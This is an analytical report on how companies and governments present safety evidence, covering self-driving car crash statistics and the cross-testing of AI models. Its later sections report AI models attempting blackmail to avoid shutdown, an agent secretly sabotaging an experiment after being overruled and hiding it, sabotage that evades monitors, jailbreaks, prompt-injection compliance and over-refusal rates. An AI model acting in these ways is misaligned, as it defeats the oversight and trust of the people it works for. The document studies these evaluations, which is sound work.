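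A lot of driving never entered the reports because California exempted automation below Level 3 on the scale engineers use, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 a human must watch the road constantly, and at Level 4 the car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions. The exemption covered the driver-assistance software in Tesla customers' cars. Tesla has logged only 562 miles of autonomous testing in the state since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*.

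California also exempted cars that a company ran under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. When a company moved from testing to commercial service, its most mature driving therefore dropped out of the record. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has such a permit for its *robotaxis*, or driverless taxis. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year.

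The rule named no company and would pass the swap test, but it couldn't show whose cars were safer. The DMV's announcement of the final year's figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What replaced the reports

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that abolish disengagement reports. Companies must instead report hard braking, stranded cars, system failures, crashes and total mileage. They have more discretion over some of these than others.

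Companies have the least discretion over what counts as a braking event. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A car braking just above that rate has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to qualify, because half a second would slow it by only about 2.5 metres per second. The car's own data determine whether an event counts, regardless of a test driver's nervousness or a manager's optimism.

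The thresholds don't show whether the car was right to brake. A car that stops for a child and a car that stops for a plastic bag each produce one event, while a car that fails to brake for the child produces none. Companies must report how the car classified the object, which should help. But companies choose their routes, events on slower streets don't count, and commercial services are exempt from this part of the rules.

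Braking data could still reveal a fault that crash reports may not show, because when a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the driver behind usually gets the blame. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the Assembly's paper cites. Federal officials also investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, over complaints that its cars braked inappropriately hard.

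A car counts as stranded, or as a "vehicle immobilization", if it stops in a traffic lane with no driver aboard, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of these conditions are observable, but a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't seem to count. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. The Assembly's paper cites this as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. On a literal reading of the definition, many of those stops would go unreported. A company might also lower its count by having remote staff advise a stuck car instead of driving it.

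System failures leave the most to the company's judgement. The company must report when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. It has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful, which was already a problem with disengagements. If a car works as designed but chooses a dangerous lane, that may not count as a malfunction.

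Companies must now report their total mileage in commercial service as well as in testing, and their crashes under either kind of permit, which is probably the best change for comparing rivals. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages. The rules still exclude driver-assistance systems, but a company can't exempt its product just by calling it driver assistance. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV proposed that it could use any relevant information to decide whether a system is Level 3 or higher.

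### Waymo against human drivers

People can disagree about which crashes count, though crashes seem less open to interpretation than disengagements. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, under a Standing General Order. For the first four years, the order covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

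Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report even those. Around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Comparing a robotaxi company's federal reports with police reports on human drivers therefore means comparing nearly all of the company's crashes with only the more serious half of human drivers' crashes.

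*Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 paper by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, tried to apply one threshold to both. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 separate incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with incomplete descriptions.

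Three reviewers read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to ignore the cost of the sensors, since a bump that would barely mark an ordinary car can wreck an expensive sensor. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They judged 159 crashes, or 22%, to be definitely or possibly serious enough to report. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Amazon's Zoox 10 and other companies 10.

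The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo had published enough data to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, and its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

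Waymo's advantage varied widely by city. It had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, but over only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the Austin result. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller difference in San Francisco may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable.

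The overall result is hard to attribute to chance or misjudgement. If chance is the only source of error, Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes give a 95% interval of about 60% to 76% fewer crashes than human drivers. The researchers' judgement adds uncertainty, especially since they worked from descriptions that the companies wrote. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have to have overlooked 139 for there to be no real difference.

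It is harder to say what the 68% applies to. In January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected researchers' objections to Waymo's own safety figures. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said it was unfair to compare cars that mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less to people who also use faster roads. IIHS dealt with part of this by leaving freeways out of the human figures, which still include other fast roads. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon pointed out that Waymo's cars travel about half their California miles empty, so fewer people are aboard to get hurt. That weakens the 81% figure for injuries but hardly affects the 68% figure for crashes.

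Koopman also thinks companies should start counting again after a major software update, because a new version could be much better or much worse. By that standard, figures from 2021 to 2024 are weak evidence about the cars on the road in late 2026. Waymo replied that it tests every major update rigorously before release. Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that nobody can judge a driverless car without knowing how much remote staff help it. Waymo answered that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance programme in line with industry best practice. Anyone comparing the software needs to know whether it or the remote staff prevented a crash, though passengers may not care.

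### Fourteen Tesla crashes

Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a human safety monitor in every car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) compared those crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles driven, or one crash every 57,000 miles. She cited a national figure of one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed eight times as often (8.75 times, by these figures).

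The 500,000-mile figure covers only crashes that people reported to the police, as EVXL points out, while the 14 include every contact that Tesla had to report. If the IIHS share of 22% applied to Tesla, about three of the 14 would be police-reportable. The result then depends on which human baseline one chooses:

| Tesla crashes counted | Human baseline | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's rate compared with humans |
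|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 times |
| All 14 | Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 times |
| All 14 | One crash per 200,000 miles, including an estimate of unreported ones | 4.0 | 3.5 times |
| 22% of 14 | One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 1.9 times |
| 22% of 14 | IIHS's human rate, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles | 3.2 | 0.9 times |

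The two rows that use police-reported crashes for both robotaxis and human drivers give different results because IIHS's human crash rate is twice the national figure. IIHS studied cities and left out freeways, where crashes are rarer. Its rate is therefore the better match for robotaxis in Austin, although it mostly covers other places.

Neither row is conclusive. With three crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The human baseline is 1.6, so Tesla's cars could be crashing less than half as often as human drivers or more than five times as often. Even if they were exactly as safe as humans, they would have three or more police-reportable crashes about 22% of the time. If they crashed twice as often as humans, the interval typically wouldn't exclude the human rate until they had driven around 3 million miles.

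The 22% is also based on other companies' cars in earlier years. Waymo's share was about 18% and Cruise's 35%, which would give an estimate of 2.5 to 5 police-reportable crashes among Tesla's 14. NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began, so a larger share of Tesla's reports might be serious. One check is to adjust for the speeds Tesla reported. In the IIHS study, 14% of crashes were police-reportable when the automated car was stationary, about 25% at 1 to 10 mph and 43% at 11 to 44 mph. Four of Tesla's 14 crashes happened with the car stationary, seven at 1 to 10 mph and three at higher speeds, which gives an estimate of 3.6.

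The crash descriptions, which Tesla released in May 2026, suggest that even 3.6 may be too high. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them. In the three faster incidents, a dog ran into the car's path and then ran away, a wing mirror touched a trailer hitch, and a punctured tyre touched a kerb. The two most serious crashes happened in July 2025. In one, an SUV ran into the back of a robotaxi moving at 2 mph, and the safety monitor later sought medical attention. In the other, a remote operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, causing a minor injury. Whether the second crash should count against Tesla depends on whether one is judging its software or its taxi service.

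The safety monitors bias the comparison the other way, in Tesla's favor. Their job was to step in before a crash, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes they prevented. Waymo's 64 crashes involved cars with nobody at the wheel. If Tesla's supervised cars only matched human drivers, its software would probably have done worse without the monitors.

The mileage is uncertain too. EVXL notes that the website Electrek extrapolated the 800,000 miles from Tesla's earnings data and that Tesla hasn't confirmed the figure. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the total at about 500,000 miles in November 2025, while Gioino gives about 700,000 paid miles for the same month. If paid miles exclude trips without a customer, the cars drove more than 700,000 miles, because at least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard.

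### Judging Waymo the same way

Gioino also writes in her article that Waymo's record supports the idea that self-driving cars are safer than people, citing 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. She therefore judges Tesla by every reported contact but Waymo by injuries.

Her figures and EVXL's allow the same calculation for Waymo. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in Austin by early 2026 and had driven 6.34 million miles there by September 2025, which gives one incident every 127,000 miles. Compared with a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, Waymo would look about four times worse than a human driver. Almost nobody draws that conclusion, and the IIHS study suggests it would be badly wrong, so the same method can't prove that Tesla is eight times worse.

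The calculation does, however, compare two companies in the same city under nearly the same reporting rule, and Tesla reported more than twice as many incidents per mile despite having monitors in its cars. Waymo's true rate was probably lower than the calculated one, because the incident count runs several months past the mileage count and some of its reports date from before NHTSA raised the threshold. Tesla's mileage is a guess and 14 incidents is a small sample, but the evidence that Tesla's cars hit things more often than Waymo's is stronger than the evidence that they hit things more often than human drivers do.

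More recent figures haven't resolved the comparison with humans. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's robotaxis drove without a monitor up to September 2026. If 22% of those were police-reportable, the robotaxis had about five such crashes. Human drivers would have four over the same distance at the national rate, or eight at IIHS's rate. The 95% interval for five crashes is 1.6 to 11.7, which includes both human figures.

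### What Waymo and Tesla publish

Waymo and Tesla mostly compare themselves with human drivers, and both report impressive numbers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) appeared in September, three months after its *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driver-assistance software. These similar-sounding claims describe different things, because Waymo's cars drive themselves, while a Tesla customer using FSD has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

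| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi mileage | Driverless miles for each city and year | Cumulative totals in earnings reports and calls |
| Robotaxi crash descriptions | Public | Redacted until May 2026 |
| Human baseline | Average drivers, in some studies with an estimate of unreported crashes added | The national average and Tesla drivers not using the software |
| Who can intervene | Remote staff | The customer in FSD cars; monitors or remote operators in robotaxis |

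Waymo and Tesla can each look safer through their choice of baseline. Adding unreported crashes to the human total makes Waymo look better, and Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as the added crashes resemble the minor ones Waymo has to report. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver-assistance technology on, compared with one per 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. But drivers can use the technology on easy roads and switch it off on difficult ones. According to Motorhead, city driving made up only 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier.

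For nearly a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that hid the description of every crash it reported. Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress and cause it financial harm, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. That risk is real, but Waymo and Zoox face it too.

While the descriptions were missing, EVXL argued that readers had to assume the worst about them, as buyers do in Milgrom's model when a salesman stays silent. That assumption turned out to be mostly wrong. The "collision with cyclist" that Electrek had listed in January was a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary Tesla. By Alvarez's labels, other road users ran into the Tesla in eight of the 17 crashes reported by then. The automated system hit something in seven, counting the crash with the dog, and a remote operator did in two. Tesla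 had withheld evidence that would have helped it, which the salesman in Milgrom's model never does.

Tesla still isn't open about everything. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reported in October that the company had redacted its federal data on a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and had "zero notable incidents". According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026), he said that any reported incidents involved others hitting Tesla's stationary cars. He also indirectly compared Tesla with Waymo, arguing that the record proved experts wrong who think a safe car needs lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo uses and Tesla doesn't.

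The record is too short to show that. At one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, an average human driver would drive 380,000 miles without a crash about 47% of the time. By the 3/n rule, going that far without a crash rules out only rates above about one crash per 127,000 miles. Tesla also decided which incidents were notable, and its engineers would surely ask Waymo to define the word if Waymo announced that it had had no notable incidents.

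Publishing mileage also exposes a company to unfavourable calculations. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash. At the average rate, 1.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, the same number as in the Tesla calculation, and Waymo's two is no more conclusive than Tesla's three. Raifman and Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, both agreed that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for clear conclusions. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more cases to analyse but also hides the less flattering death rate.

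Raifman could make that calculation only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Joseph Young of IIHS told Zipper that Waymo dominates the discussion because it has driven enough to study and releases its mileage voluntarily, while data on Zoox and Tesla don't support any conclusions. People can therefore check and dispute a rate for Waymo, but have only lists of incidents for its rivals. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) describes individual Tesla crashes at 1, 2, 4 and 17 mph, then gives Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. It also mentions one Waymo incident, in which a car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

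That incident also shows how much a full account can help a company. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind an SUV and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child. By Waymo's own modelling, a human driver would have hit the child at about twice the speed. Electrek praised Waymo's openness. But the comparison with a human driver is Waymo's own evaluation of a single case, and journalists would rightly want more than Tesla's word if Tesla made the same claim.

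### Cruise's paused video

Cruise lost its business over one crash and what it told regulators about the crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. According to the Assembly's paper, California withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Zipper adds that state regulators later fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful.

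Even if every frame Cruise showed was genuine, the regulators would have believed that its car reacted to an accident by stopping, when it had made the victim's injuries worse. A video that ends at a convenient moment can mislead as badly as a demonstration picked from ten attempts. The incomplete video also gave regulators a reason to doubt whatever else Cruise had told them, including reports they couldn't check.

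The California DMV had treated Cruise more gently only two months earlier. Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine, and the DMV settled for a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The contrast suggests the video mattered, but the October crash was also much more serious than the earlier incidents. The DMV had also acted quickly against another company, Pony.ai, in a case where nobody seems to have hidden anything. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit soon after the crash was reported. It let Pony.ai back on the road with safety drivers about a year later. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024.

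The public record didn't contain a reliable crash rate for Cruise, so a high crash rate can't have caused its downfall. The IIHS researchers later judged that 50 of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 89 of Waymo's. They didn't have the mileage data to work out whether Cruise's crash rate was worse than Waymo's, or worse than human drivers' would have been on the same streets.

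## When developers and governments test a rival's system

A company can test a competitor's system itself instead of relying on what the competitor publishes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, but the reports still show how each company explained failures in its own models and in its rival's.

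### What the two companies found

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, so the results show how the models had learned to behave, not how well protected the products were. OpenAI ran four of its own models through the same tests for comparison.

| OpenAI's test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
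| Conflicting instructions | Users press the model to break the operator's rules | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly worse |
| Facts without web access | Questions about real people and other short factual questions | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
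| Scheming | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each, that tempt an agent to cheat or lie | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

Anthropic's tests looked for bad behaviour in long simulated conversations and invented workplaces. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. In extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

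Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI said differences in access, and its familiarity with its own models, made a fair comparison difficult. Anthropic disclosed that most of its tests ran through text-based software that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required writing the start of the model's answer for it, which OpenAI doesn't let outsiders do. Anthropic left out o3-pro because, as VentureBeat reported, it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported. Claude models also did much of the scoring, which is a concern because model judges often favour their own side.

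### Explaining away failures

OpenAI sometimes made excuses for its own models that it didn't make for Claude. Its summary criticised Claude for refusing so many factual questions and for still having low accuracy when it did answer. It then noted that o3 and o4-mini had made more errors "in a challenging setting that restricts tool use". Claude was tested under the same restriction, which is at least as good an excuse for refusing to answer as it is for guessing wrong.

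The detailed results also show that, on the short factual questions, o3's ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as Claude's. Suppose two models are right half the time they answer. One answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The second is more useful only if a right answer helps more than a wrong one hurts. Since o3 and Claude were about equally accurate when they answered, it was unfair to mention low accuracy only for Claude.

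OpenAI mentioned seven times that it had since released GPT-5, usually to say that GPT-5 had improved on a weakness. It never mentioned that Anthropic had also released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. It described o3's good results on Anthropic's tests as external validation, but said the weaknesses those tests found mostly matched problems it was already working on.

In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI checked a result that favoured its own models. Its automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI could have published these scores unchecked, but its staff read many of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader scored blunt refusals correctly but often misclassified polite redirections, which were more common from Claude. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without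 saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants instead, and the grader marked this as a failure.

Anthropic's explanations weren't entirely neutral either. In a test called SHADE-Arena, models try to complete a secret harmful task alongside their assigned work without getting caught. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to Claude's greater general ability as an agent, and found that o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage after adjusting for ability. The adjustment helps show whether a model is better at evading oversight than its general ability would suggest. But the unadjusted figure, on which Claude was more worrying, is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much damage a model could do.

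Both companies therefore gave explanations that softened at least one of their own bad results. OpenAI did so more than once, but it also made the largest correction in a competitor's favour. Both published their reasoning along with their scores, so readers can check each explanation.

### An abandoned repeat and a one-sided test

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made a second agreement to test each other's models in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, described the draft as legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed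 to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, but no second exchange of tests seems to have taken place.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles to rivals testing each other's systems. First, a tester can use a rival's answers to train its own model, and it learns where the rival's safeguards fail. Second, a company that releases a model after a documented warning from a rival might face much greater liability if the model causes harm. The first obstacle seems weaker if the deal covers only commercial models, because any paying customer can already question those. The liability risk gives each company a reason not to want such warnings. It might also make testers more lenient, since each knows the other will report on its models too.

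There was distrust on other grounds too. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude and accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

A developer can still test its rivals without their agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, in work that involved Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations. In one simulation, an AI agent in a research team has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its boss has overruled it. The researchers ran this 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The only other model to hide its interference was Kimi K2.6, in one run. The five Claude models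 each interfered in between 2 and 13 runs but always told the team.

Readers might suspect that Anthropic went looking for a scenario that made Google look bad. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and adapted the scenario to the models they were working with, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found what makes it fail. They had worked mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison between those two is fairer than the rest. Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of its 20 runs and secretly in none. The 95% interval for the rate of secret interference is about 34% to 74% for Gemini, also from 20 runs, and 0% to 16% for Opus 4.5. The difference is real in this scenario, though the researchers also chose which scenarios to publish.

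They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, which removes the worry about Claude grading Claude. But Gemini voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

### When a developer's own test favours a rival

A result that hurts the company publishing it is often more convincing than one that helps it. Suppose the better of two models wins a neutral test 80% of the time. A reader who began undecided should then be 80% confident that the winner is better. But if firm A builds the test, it may choose tasks that suit its own model, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose A's model now wins 95% of the time if it is better and 70% of the time if it is worse. If it wins, the same reader should be only about 58% confident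 that it is better, but if it loses, the reader should be about 86% confident that the rival's model is better.

If A's agent wins, the likelihood ratio is only 95/70, or about 1.4, and the reader's confidence in A should rise to 58%. If B's agent wins, the ratio is 30/5, or 6 in B's favour, and the reader should be 86% confident in B. B's win on A's test is better evidence than a win on a neutral test, because A's test is slanted against B.

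OpenAI has published at least two results in which a rival's model beat its own. SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, gave models freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, about $400,000, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's just under half the time, compared with about 40% for GPT-5. Less than three months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 and advertised that it had matched or beaten the experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, a new record.

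The later record should be discounted more than Claude's earlier win, because by then OpenAI had had time to improve its models on the kind of work GDPval measures. GDPval also shows why publishing a result against its own interest is little evidence of a company's motives. A developer may be happy to publish a test its model loses if it expects its next model to win, and the loss makes the test look impartial. Claude's win also doesn't show that it was better at anything GDPval left out.

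A developer's report that its own model lost to a rival's can be weak evidence if the test was built around its model's weaknesses. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI tested Claude on conflicting instructions by replaying conversations that human testers at OpenAI had found while looking for weaknesses in particular models. OpenAI called Claude's strong result "expected" for this reason, which is fair. If a test built this way makes the developer's model lose 60% of the time when it is better and 90% of the time when it is worse, a loss has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of the model being worse. By the same standard, losses by Anthropic's models on scenarios developed against Claude should also be discounted.

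OpenAI had also developed most of its scheming test scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. The two companies' models still did about equally well. If OpenAI's newer models shared the smaller ones' weaknesses, the results slightly understate how well they did compared with the other company's models.

### The American government on DeepSeek

A government can care which country's chatbots succeed even though it doesn't sell any itself. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that September. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, running DeepSeek's downloadable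 models on its own servers.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. For the security tests, CAISI used the DeepSeek model it considered most secure. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

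The choice of tests is open to criticism. CAISI asked every model the same questions and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, but it had no matching test for misleading American government narratives. If a Chinese agency published only the reverse test, American officials would surely call it propaganda. A symmetric test would cover false claims from several governments, and DeepSeek might still do worst.

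The security results are harder to dismiss, because a bank has good reason to ask whether any supplier's model resists well-known attacks. Still, American developers may have specifically trained their models to resist a widely known jailbreak, so 94% against 8% could exaggerate the difference. Testing DeepSeek's models without the filters on DeepSeek's own website is also fair if the bank plans to download them, but a bank that would use DeepSeek's online service needs a different test.

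Officials also claimed more than the tests could support. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof that American AI dominates. Buyers can judge the measurements separately from this claim, and anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. In its cost comparison, CAISI could look for the best bargain among several American models. This is appropriate for a buyer who can choose any of them, but it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general.

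### Weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak

Judgments about rivals can also affect how a developer protects the public from its own models. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will add once their models reach certain dangerous abilities. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, when Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined them in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. At least six of the frameworks measured risk partly against what competitors had released, or seemed to. The wording below was in force then, but companies often revise these documents.

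| Company | Wording in October 2025 | Evidence about the rival it required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | None specified |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has the ability and lacks comparable safeguards |
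| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model's abilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | None specified |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | None specified |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information" | None specified |
| Amazon | Considers help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | None specified |

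Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses were the most explicit. OpenAI also promised to announce any change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Neither explained how it would determine what a rival's model could do.

The argument for such clauses is that if terrorists can already get a dangerous model from one company, another company's expensive safeguards may do little to stop them. This is reasonable, but Williams and colleagues point out that a company relying on it has to be right about three things: that the rival's model is that capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those weaker safeguards wouldn't make the world more dangerous.

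Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it added them as a precaution. Uncertainty is a good reason to add safeguards, but if a company also assumed that a competitor's model was dangerous whenever it was unsure, it could use that assumption to justify removing its own safeguards. It should therefore demand stronger evidence of danger before removing safeguards in response to a rival's model than before adding them to its own. This asymmetry is justified because removing safeguards by mistake exposes the public to harm, while adding unnecessary ones mostly costs the company money.

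A rival's safeguards are also easy to underestimate, because some are confidential and others don't show in the model's answers. Suppose firms A and B each have safeguards worth 10 points, 3 of which outsiders can't see. A sees 7 at B, decides it can relax, and drops to 8. B then sees 5 at A and drops to 6, so A sees 3 and drops to 4. At every step, each firm believes it is still the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts would prevent this only if the company could see the hidden points.

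Even firms with perfect information could lower the standard together. If every company may be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

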